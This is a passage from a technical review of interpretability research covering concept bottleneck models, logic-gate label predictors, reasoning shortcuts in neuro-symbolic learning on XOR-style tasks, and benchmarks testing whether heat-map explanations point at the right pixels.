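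Interventions are more informative, though the team ran them on photographs of birds and celebrities, not on the toy data. Correcting concepts hardly changed the hybrid model's accuracy, which suggests that its label predictor made little use of the named concepts. The embedding model's accuracy improved, as expected. It also stayed mostly intact after a few wrong corrections, which the team counts as a benefit because users make mistakes. They suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the label. If so, the model's prediction does not depend on the stated concepts alone, and those concepts are an incomplete explanation of it.

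Whether this is a defect depends on what the bottleneck is for. When the recorded concepts are incomplete, as on Dot, no model can reach 97% from the concepts alone. A user who wants accurate predictions and some ability to correct them may accept the extra information, but one who wants to know the rule needs a bottleneck that excludes that information and a label predictor that can express the rule.

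### Learning the rule with logic gates

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) replaces the purely linear label predictor with a layer of logic gates. Each gate takes two concept values, a and b, and computes all 16 logical functions of two inputs in a form that also works for fractions. AND becomes ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. The gate learns a probability for each function, multiplies the function's output by that probability and passes on the largest result. A linear layer then combines the gate outputs into class scores. The list of functions comes from Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues' *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*.

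The team tested whether the gates find known rules. The model recovered c₁ ⊕ c₂ (⊕ means XOR) on two-input XOR and, with two layers of gates, c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ c₃ on three-input XOR. The team compared it with Deep Concept Reasoner, a rule-learning model from 2023 whose rules use AND, OR and NOT. Deep Concept Reasoner's rule for two-input XOR was "c₁ and not c₂, or c₂ and not c₁". The formula for three inputs needs four such clauses.

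| | LogicCBM parameters | Deep Concept Reasoner parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-input XOR | 16 | 180 |
| Three-input XOR | 48 | 783 |

LogicCBMs and Deep Concept Reasoner both found a correct rule for two-input XOR. The LogicCBM formula is shorter because LogicCBMs have a symbol for XOR and Deep Concept Reasoner does not. The shorter formula is easier to read, but that doesn't mean LogicCBMs discovered a better rule.

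### What a rule proves when it is on the menu

Each gate chooses from 16 functions, including XOR. These are all the possible logical functions of two inputs, so any two-input rule the designer picked would be among the options. Vemuri and colleagues also trained the XOR models directly on the truth tables, which have four rows for two inputs and eight for three. The four rows of the two-input table rule out every function except XOR. The result shows that gradient training can select the right gate, but the model did not have to recognise concepts or predict unseen cases.

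Supplying a list of 16 functions also removes the slow start that ordinary networks have on XOR, because the model only has to choose from the list instead of finding a hidden combination. XOR is on the list and matches the label perfectly. Apart from XOR's complement, no other function on the list has a correlation with the label stronger than 0.58.

Three-input XOR is a somewhat stronger test because no single gate computes it, so the model has to combine gates. The recovered formula may still not be unique. Two "equal" gates in sequence compute the same function as two XOR gates, since the second inversion cancels the first. We therefore can't tell from the labels which version the designer intended.

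Vemuri and colleagues' CLEVR-Logic dataset adds the step from image to concept. It contains computer-generated scenes with spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders, and each class follows a logical rule about which shapes appear. One class requires exactly one of two shapes. Two others require both or neither of them, together with the presence or absence of a third. LogicCBM recovered all three rules without errors, while Deep Concept Reasoner's error rates were between 0.4% and 1.7%. With only two training runs per model, differences this small don't establish a ranking. LogicCBM also learned from the true concept values, so the experiment tests how well it finds a rule over concepts already named.

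Koloski et al. (2025) report that their network, HorNets, reliably retrieves logical clauses from generated data, including a noisy version of XNOR, the complement of XOR. HorNets uses a polynomial-like activation function and explicitly models some combinations of features. This helps it learn XNOR, whose formula, 1 − a − b + 2ab, contains the product of the two inputs. Products are useful for many other rules too, so this design helps more broadly than a ready-made XNOR gate would.

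A stricter test would withhold the gate that matches the rule, as Malafaia and colleagues did in 2024 when they left XOR out of MultiFIX's formula search. A LogicCBM could still build XOR from simpler gates by subtracting the output of an AND gate from that of an OR gate in its final linear layer. Vemuri and colleagues tested a reduced set of eight functions without XOR, but only on real photographs. Accuracy on the bird dataset fell from 81.1% to 63.3%, but the reduced set also lacked implication, NAND, NOR and several other functions, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of XOR.

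On real data, the learned gates are harder to interpret as discoveries. The bird model has 250 gates over 312 concepts, so it covers about 0.5% of the possible pairs. Vemuri and colleagues found that random pairs worked as well as learned ones. A gate may therefore connect two concepts only because they were randomly paired at the start, and a different initial pairing could produce other rules with similar accuracy. The team interprets one XOR gate as a rule that a grasshopper sparrow has either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both, and there is no known formula to check this against, as there was for the toy rules.

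Leakage may also affect these gates, because they receive fractional concept values. The bird model reached 81.6% label accuracy with a concept-loss weight of 0.01, but only 47.2% at 0.1 and 41.9% at 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* warns that weak concept supervision makes leakage more likely, and the pattern would fit a model that relies on inaccurate concept values to predict well. A heavily weighted concept loss could also outweigh the label loss during training. Replacing all concept values with the true ones and measuring label accuracy again would help distinguish these explanations.

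## XOR on handwritten digits: right labels from wrong concepts

The concept bottleneck models above were trained with the true concept values. Neuro-symbolic models are usually trained with only the labels, but they are given the rule in advance. A neural network predicts the concepts from the input, and a fixed logical formula turns them into the label. The formula is meant to push the network towards the right concepts, since wrong ones should produce wrong labels, but XOR is a simple case where wrong concepts can still produce the right labels.

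Suppose the input is two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and the label is the XOR of the two digits. The network estimates the probability that each digit is a 1, p₁ and p₂. DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, then adds up the probabilities of the digit pairs that make the label 1:

P(label = 1) = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.2, the result is 0.74. A network that has both digits backwards outputs 0.1 and 0.8, which also gives 0.74. Training compares only this result with the label, so both networks get the same loss.

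*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" only for wrong concept readings that, like this one, fit the training labels as well as any model can. The term excludes ordinary mistakes, which longer training or more examples could fix.

Their analysis covers two systems besides DeepProbLog. The semantic loss penalizes concept readings that contradict the label under the rule, while a separate network layer predicts the label. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the network to make the rule as true as possible. Marconato and colleagues prove that when the concepts determine the label, all three systems have the same deterministic shortcuts, meaning shortcuts that always give the same reading for the same true concepts.

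### Counting the solutions by hand

For small tasks, we can count the deterministic readings that get all the labels right. We assume that each image has one correct reading, that the training set contains every combination of digits, and that the model predicts every label correctly. The count includes the intended reading, so a count of 1 means there are no shortcuts.

Suppose first that one network sees both images together and can give any reading for any pair.

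| True digits | Readings with the right XOR label | Readings with the right AND label |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00, 11 | 00, 01, 10 |
| 01 | 01, 10 | 00, 01, 10 |
| 10 | 01, 10 | 00, 01, 10 |
| 11 | 00, 11 | 11 |

The network's reading of one row doesn't constrain its reading of another, so XOR has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 solutions and AND has 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27.

If each image has its own reader with no access to the other image, each reader has only four options: report the digit correctly, invert it, always answer 0, or always answer 1. Under XOR, a change in either digit changes the label, so neither reader can give a constant answer. Every label is wrong if only one reader inverts its digit, but right if both or neither do, so XOR still allows two solutions.

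With AND, only the intended mapping from digits to values fits the labels. The pair 11 has the label 1, so both readers must read a 1 as 1. The pair 01 has the label 0, and since the second reader reads its 1 as 1, the first must read its 0 as 0. By the same reasoning, the pair 10 requires the second reader to read its 0 as 0.

A designer can also use the same reader for every image, so that any inversion applies to all the digits. Each inverted digit flips the XOR once. With an even number of digits, the flips cancel out and the inverted reading still gives the right labels, but with an odd number it gets every label wrong.

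| Digits in the XOR | One network reads all digits jointly | Separate reader per digit | One shared reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | About 281 trillion | 8 | 2 |

In the column for separate readers, XOR has 2^(k−1) solutions for k digits, because any even number of readers can invert their digits without changing the label. AND has one solution in each of the last two columns, whatever the number of digits.

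These counts agree with the formula for joint reading in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023). The formula multiplies together the values of nⁿ for each label, where n is the number of concept combinations that produce that label. This gives 2² × 2² = 16 for XOR, 3³ × 1¹ = 27 for AND and 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 for three-bit XOR.

The assumption of complete data matters more for AND than for XOR. If the training set lacks the pair 11, every AND label is 0, and two separate readers have 8 solutions instead of 1. XOR still has 2 solutions, because the other three pairs rule out every wrong one except the double inversion.

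In principle, a model could give equal probability to equally good readings, such as one half each to 01 and 10 for a pair with the XOR label 1. But DeepProbLog estimates each digit independently, and two independent probabilities of one half also allow 00 and 11, so the label would be right only half the time. As *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes, such a model ends up with one reading without evidence for it. Some newer methods represent this uncertainty by training several different concept readers, or one whose digit predictions can depend on each other. These methods can show a user that the concepts are ambiguous, but the labels still don't determine which reading is right.

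Counting shortcuts by hand soon becomes impractical as tasks grow. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and counting them is #P-complete, so no known method does either quickly on all large tasks.

### Three raw bits and four handwritten digits

Marconato and colleagues tested the three-bit case in 2023. They gave the network the true bits as numbers, so it didn't have to recognise handwriting, and trained it on all eight combinations. For each of the three systems, they kept training new models until 30 had fitted the labels almost perfectly. The table shows how many of these had learned a shortcut, and includes results for adding two handwritten digits from 0 to 9.

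| Task and reader | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit XOR, joint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three-bit XOR, shared | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit addition, joint | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Digit addition, shared | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the number of possible solutions. A shared reader has only one solution on three-bit XOR. It also has only one on the addition task, because two images of the same digit c must sum to 2c, which fixes the reading of c. But the XOR result depends on the number of bits being odd. With two or four bits, a shared reader could swap 0 and 1 and still get every label right.

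The four-digit version uses real handwriting. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying shortcuts. One of them, MNLogic, places images of handwritten zeros and ones side by side and computes the label with any logical formula the user chooses.

The suite also includes a program that counts a task's solutions before any training. For three bits and complete data, it finds 6 for AND and 24 for XOR. These counts are six times the 1 and 4 above because the program also lets the model report the bits in any of their six orders. With a single training example, XOR has 192 solutions, while AND has 48 if the example's label is 1 and 336 if it is 0.

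For the MNLogic experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples of the XOR of four digits, without concept labels. DeepProbLog had a separate reader for each digit. Over five runs, its label accuracy was 0.99 ± 0.01 and its concept accuracy was 0.51 ± 0.06. A concept bottleneck model, which also had to learn the rule, had a label accuracy of 0.95 ± 0.10 and a concept accuracy of 0.50 ± 0.05.

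Bortolotti and colleagues interpret the 50% as a sign that the models favor neither the intended digits nor the shortcut. The published figures rule out the possibility that some runs got every digit right and others got every digit backwards, as would happen with a shared reader. If each of five runs scored either 0 or 1, their average would be a multiple of 0.2 and, for an average near one half, their standard deviation would be about 0.5.

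The eight solutions for separate readers offer a better explanation:

| Digits inverted | Number of solutions | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| Two | 6 | 50% |
| All four | 1 | 0% |

Most of the solutions invert exactly two digits, so a typical run would get half of its concepts right. If all eight solutions were equally likely, the chance that five runs in a row would all invert exactly two digits would be about 24%.

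The spread of 0.06 is still unexplained. A model that inverts two digits classifies exactly two of the four correctly in every example, so concept accuracy should hardly vary between runs. A network that processed all four digits jointly and learned an arbitrary solution would average 50% concept accuracy with a spread of about 0.06, which fits the figures but conflicts with the description of the models. Explaining this discrepancy would require the scores of the individual runs.

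### What the remedies do

Researchers have tested several ways to rule out shortcuts besides changing the reader. The simplest is to label some of the concepts. On XOR with a shared reader, labeling the digit in one image is enough to rule out the inverse solution, which reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0.

A model that reads the digits jointly needs far more concept labels. In three-bit XOR, labelling the concepts in six of the eight combinations, three for each XOR label, still leaves 4 × 4 = 16 solutions. Marconato, Teso and Passerini point out that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with every added bit.

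A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to rebuild the input from the concepts, so different inputs must get different readings. This reduces the 65,536 joint solutions of three-bit XOR to 4! × 4! = 576. In the team's experiment, the model still learned a shortcut. The penalty cannot exclude an inverted reading, because inverted digits contain the same information as correct ones.

An entropy term rewards the model for using all concept values equally often, which discourages it from reading every image as the same digit. But if zeros and ones are equally common, they stay equally common when the model swaps them, so the entropy term doesn't prevent the swap either.

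Training on several tasks at once can rule out more wrong concepts. If the model must predict both the XOR and the AND of the same two digits, a model that swaps 0 and 1 fails because it reads 11 as 00, which has a different AND label.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested these remedies on digit addition with a shared reader. They trained on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, which give eight equations:

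- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

A model can satisfy all the even equations by reading 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. The paper counts seven solutions for each group and 49 in total, but solving the equations for digits from 0 to 9 gives six for each group and 36 in total.

The table shows F1 scores for the concepts, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts a digit with the share of that digit's images it identifies.

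| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
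| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

In theory, labelling 4 and 9 should be enough to determine the other digits. Once the model recognizes 4 correctly, the equations determine 6 and 8, and then 0 and 2. Recognizing 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way. But those labels barely helped two of the three systems until the team added the entropy term.

The counts assume perfect training, which these models did not always achieve. DeepProbLog with concept labels scored only 84.9 on the sums, so it did not reach any of the counted solutions. In Logic Tensor Networks, the concept labels interfered with the rest of the training, and the team gave them a weight of only 0.01. The semantic loss may have improved less because its separate label layer doesn't have to follow the rule exactly.

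A second experiment gave the model the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3) and asked for their sum, their product or both. The sums allow two solutions, one of which reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products leave the reading of 2 completely open. Only the intended reading satisfies both. The concept scores were:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
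| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

If training were equally likely to reach either solution for the sum, about half the runs should have found the intended digits. The scores near zero suggest that training strongly favoured the wrong solution, which uses only three different digits instead of four. We can find the possible mistakes by counting solutions, but not how likely each one is.

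Combining tasks worked very well, but it requires finding a second task that depends on the same concepts. A more recent proposal, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), builds background knowledge about which concepts are plausible into the training objective. On XOR, this could rule out the inverse only if the background knowledge treats 0 and 1 differently, for instance because ones are rarer.

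### When the model also learns the rule

The rule is often unknown, so the model has to learn it together with the concepts. In this setting, Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call a solution that fits the labels perfectly a joint reasoning shortcut if it is neither the intended solution nor an equivalent relabelling of it, like those in MultiFIX.

A free rule allows many more of these. Take two-bit XOR with joint reading, and let the model fill in the four-row truth table of its rule as it likes. If n rows have the output 0, each of the two digit pairs with the label 0 has n possible readings, and each of the two with the label 1 has 4 − n. Adding up all possible tables gives

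4 × 1² × 3² + 6 × 2² × 2² + 4 × 3² × 1² = 168

combinations of reading and rule, compared with 16 when the rule is fixed. Only 8 of the 168 are acceptable (two orders of the concepts times four ways to invert them). In one of the others, the network works out the XOR itself and reports it as the first "digit", and the learned rule simply copies that digit.

Bortolotti and colleagues study a larger version of XOR, in which the label is whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Using only the digits 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when it is learned.

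They also prove when a model must recover both the concepts and the rule. Four conditions have to hold:

- Each input determines its concepts.
- The concepts determine the label.
- If the model hedges between two concept combinations with different labels, it is less confident than it would be with the more decisive of the two alone.
- The task has no deterministic joint shortcuts.

Any model that meets these conditions and fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts and rule, apart from reordering and renaming. Two-bit XOR with separate readers has no joint shortcuts. Each reader can invert its digit or not, and only one truth table fits each of the four combinations, so all four solutions are acceptable. By this standard, XOR is recoverable, even though a model with a fixed rule might learn both digits inverted.

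The experiments broadly follow the theory. On ordinary digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts, most models recovered the concepts and the rule well. On the odd-or-even task, all the models used a shared digit reader, but their concepts were poor:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck, no concept labels | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
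| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilities | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The rule score measures how well the learned rule predicts labels from the true concepts. Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rule as a truth table, left about 80% of the ten digit values unused in both versions. This would be expected if it mapped every even digit to one value and every odd digit to another. Those two values are enough to predict the label, since the sum is odd exactly when one digit is odd and the other is even.

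Such a model can still fail on new combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the same task without any pairs in which the first digit was even and the second odd, then tested it on only those pairs. A model can fit the training data by learning the rule "the first digit is odd and the second is even", but it will then mislabel every test pair.

| Extra training signal | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
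|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for the concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The rule labels give the model the answer that follows from the true concepts, but they don't help if its own concepts are wrong. Concept labels alone don't determine the rule's answer for the missing combination. Even with both kinds of labels, the rule score on the new pairs was only 0.69.

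The team also tried reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered copies of an image alike and different images differently. None of these raised the concept or rule scores above what concept labels achieved, although contrastive learning stopped the model from merging different digits.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Some autonomous driving rules have the same weakness. The self-driving car described earlier, which classifies pedestrians as red lights, stops every time it should because the rule is to stop for both. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues imagine using its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving.

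The team looked for poor concepts in BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images. Each image has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 concepts such as red lights, pedestrians and lane markings. The team trained DeepProbLog with a set of traffic rules on about 16,000 images. By their formula, these rules allow about 10⁹⁰³ deterministic solutions.

| Training signal | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
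|---|---|---|
| Actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Without concept labels, the model predicted actions slightly better but recognised the concepts much less well. For some actions, it predicted the same concepts for every scene. Shortcuts don't explain all the errors, since the concept score stayed near 60 even with full labels, and the team found that many of the labels for left turns were wrong. But the concept labels raised the score by about 21 points, so the traffic rules and correct actions alone were not enough to teach the model the concepts. These scores average over all 21 concepts, so they don't show how often the model confused pedestrians with red lights.

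rsbench includes a computer-generated version of the driving task to test the ambulance scenario. When the rules changed to allow driving through red lights in an emergency, DeepProbLog's action score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72. Both had concept scores below 0.5.

A higher concept score did not always mean a smaller drop. A concept bottleneck model trained with some concept labels had the best concept score, 0.61, but its action score fell from 0.60 to 0.45. A model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, had the lowest concept score, 0.43, but its action score fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. CLIP has no named concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate them from its internal activity with a method they describe as unreliable. The low concept score may therefore understate what the model had learned.

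## Shapes in known positions: do explanations point at the right pixels?

When a dataset has no concept labels, researchers often check a model with a heat map of the pixels that mattered most for a prediction. A separate method computes the heat map from the trained model, and that method can fail even when the model is right. For example, a network might recognise circles perfectly while its heat map highlights an empty corner of the image. With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows exactly which pixels determine the label, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the heat map is wrong. If a designer puts a known shape in a known position, researchers can measure how much of the heat map falls on the shape.

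The MultiFIX heat maps come from Grad-CAM, which adds up maps A₁, A₂ and so on of where the network's learned patterns occur. Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, set each weight αₖ to the output's gradient with respect to the map Aₖ, averaged over all positions:

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

Taking the maximum removes negative values, so a region that lowers the output doesn't appear on the heat map. A feature that means "no circle" can therefore have a faint heat map when a circle is present. The map is also coarse. For a 200 × 200 image, an 18-layer ResNet ends in maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell is about 29 pixels wide.

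### Hiding shapes in noise

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested 16 explanation methods on images with hidden tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, and every task uses a T-shaped and an L-shaped tetromino. The last column gives the average test accuracy across all backgrounds for the study's two kinds of neural network, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network.

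| Task | What determines the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | T near the top left, or L near the bottom right | 86–100% |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it | 86–100% |
| Shifted and rotated | T or L, anywhere in the image and in any of four orientations | 89–100% |
| XOR | Whether T and L have the same or opposite brightness | 99.9–100% |

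In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes in fixed positions:

image = α(±T ± L) + (1 − α) × background.

A plus sign makes a shape brighter than its surroundings and a minus sign makes it darker. The label is 0 if the signs match and 1 if they differ. All four combinations are equally common.

The backgrounds are white noise, in which every pixel is independent; blurred noise, in which nearby pixels resemble each other; and ordinary photographs. The weight α sets how visible the shapes are. The team chose it so that the networks reached at least 80% accuracy, then scored heat maps only for images the networks classified correctly.

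Some of the 16 methods measure how the output changes with each pixel, and others alter parts of the image and observe the result. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The list includes Guided Grad-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient map.

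For comparison, Clark and colleagues also scored four "heat maps" that don't use the model: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself. The edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, highlight places where brightness changes sharply.

### Scores against a simple edge filter

One score is the share of total importance that falls on the shapes. On XOR, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are softened, so a uniform heat map would score at least 12.5%.

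Another score, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move to match the shapes:

score = 1 − average distance moved / longest distance in the image.

The longest distance is about 89 pixels, so a heat map whose importance is on average 10 pixels off target still scores 0.89. A poor explanation can therefore get a high score.

No explanation method was best overall, and most did worse on blurred noise than on white noise. On blurred noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods in both the XOR task and the shifted-and-rotated task. Networks with similar accuracy could yield heat maps of very different quality.

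The edge filter succeeds largely because the blurred background changes gradually, while the shapes have fairly sharp edges. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the same reason and show that the filters fail on brain scans with artificial lesions because the lesions lack clear edges. The comparison still matters, because an edge filter produces the same picture whatever the model has learned. If a heat map matches the shapes no better than that picture does, the match is poor evidence about the model.

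Fixed positions also help some methods. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the typical signal in the data, did best on XOR, where both shapes are always in the same place, and worse when the shapes moved.

Even a perfect XOR heat map would not show which rule the model learned. It would mark the T and the L in every image, and the same map would be correct for any of the ten two-input rules that depend on both shapes, including AND and OR. The scores also don't measure whether a pixel raises or lowers the output, so they can't detect an inverted concept.

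### Pixels that help without being informative

Clark and colleagues attribute the poor results on blurred noise to suppressor variables, inputs that carry no information about the label by themselves but help the model cancel noise in other inputs. In a blurred background, a pixel just outside the T has nearly the same noise as one just inside it, so a network can subtract the outer pixel from the inner one to make the shape clearer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. A model may still need the patient's age, because normal blood pressure rises with age.

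Gjølbye and colleagues work through an XOR version. Two independent hidden numbers, s₁ and s₂, determine the label, which is whether they have the same sign. A third number, d, is noise. The model receives

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The best model cancels the noise by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. A gradient method measures each input's importance by how fast this product changes as that input changes, which gives |s₂| for x₁, |s₁| for x₂ and |s₁ − s₂| for x₃.

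| s₁ | s₂ | Same sign? | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ | Importance of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Whenever the signs differ, the pure noise input x₃ gets more importance than x₁ or x₂. Since s₁ and s₂ are standard normal, x₃ gets about 41% more importance than either on average.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the heat map is for. Changing x₃ while the other inputs stay fixed changes the output, so a method that reports which inputs affect the model should include x₃. But when the noise d changes, all three inputs change together and the output stays the same, so in that sense the model is independent of the noise.

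Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the inputs a model uses. But they object that people want heat maps to reveal flawed models or suggest scientific discoveries, and both uses require the highlighted inputs to be related to the label. They also criticise a common test of heat maps, which removes the highlighted inputs and checks whether accuracy drops. Removing x₃ would lower accuracy, so a heat map that highlights it would pass the test. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that several methods give importance to suppressors in a two-input linear task.

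XOR is a problem for this critique too. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an input as important if it statistically depends on the label. By that definition, no single pixel of the T or the L is important in the XOR task, because neither shape is informative alone. *XAI-TRIS* avoids the problem by also counting pixels that the designer linked to the label, but applying this to real data would require already knowing which pixels those are.

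Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, address this problem with Shapley values, which average the effect of learning one input over every set of other inputs that might already be known. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is their product. Learning x₁ first does not change the prediction, but learning it after x₂ reveals the label, so its Shapley value is half the label. Considering inputs together gives XOR inputs nonzero values, but it also does so for suppressors. In their example, a high blood sugar reading is less suspicious if the patient has just eaten a large breakfast, so ordinary Shapley values make it look as if the breakfast protects against diabetes. Their remedy removes this false association but requires knowing which variables cause which.

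### Attempted repairs and a watermark test

Gjølbye and colleagues propose a fix called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the model near one data point, then measures how strongly each input varies with that approximation's output in similar training data. In the XOR example, the importance of x₃ falls to zero if the inputs vary together near that data point as they do in the whole dataset. PatternLocal clearly beat other explanation methods on the XOR and shifted-and-rotated tasks, though edge filters matched or beat it on shifted shapes in blurred noise. The team tuned every method's settings on images with known answers, which users of real data don't have.

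Another repair removes correlations between pixels before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tested five ways of doing this on an 8 × 8 version of XAI-TRIS in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026). The best three brought the average scores on blurred noise close to those on white noise, but the gains varied between explanation methods and models. Only one of the five, partial regression, removes the suppressor completely in a simple two-input problem, but it was among the least effective on the images.

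Another experiment suggests that suppressors are only part of the problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the dataset, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

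The team then made heat maps with five methods, not including Grad-CAM. All five strongly highlighted the watermark, even in networks trained without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while the way the network was trained explained at most 3%. Some importance is reasonable even in networks trained without the watermark, since adding it to half the test images lowered their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. But the maps should have given it much more importance in the networks that relied on it.

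Heat maps do sometimes highlight the right pixels. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) planted signals in artificial time series. When a convolutional network processed a whole series as an image, its heat maps highlighted the informative pixels. With networks designed for time series, the maps often highlighted the right moment but included nearly every variable at that moment.

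### Does a concept detector look at the right region?

Researchers have asked the same question about the concept detectors in concept bottleneck models. A detector that identifies a bird's tail from its head may have perfect concept accuracy but will fail on a bird with an unusual tail.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations point at the right pixels, using images of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, such as the four of clubs, and the label is the poker hand. Each version of the dataset has 10,000 images. The team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to measure how much of the positive importance on the three cards fell on the right one.

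| Training data | Concept accuracy | Importance on the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Varied poker hands | 99.91% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Same three cards for each type of hand | 99.99% | Low for most cards |
| Varied poker hands, no concept labels | 50.25% | About 30–40% |

The detectors with the highest concept accuracy were the worst at locating their concepts. In their training data, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so a network could use either card to detect the other. Training on more varied combinations of cards removed this shortcut.

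Visual prominence can't easily explain this test's result, even though the test relies on heat maps. All three cards stand out about equally, so a method that only responded to prominent shapes would assign about a third of the importance to each.

The team's results on chest X-rays are less clear. In a version of the data where findings occurred in fixed combinations, the heat maps highlighted similar areas for every finding. With natural combinations, the maps differed more, but at most about 40% of the importance fell inside the regions radiologists marked. Concept accuracy was only 75%, so some of the detectors may have been poor.

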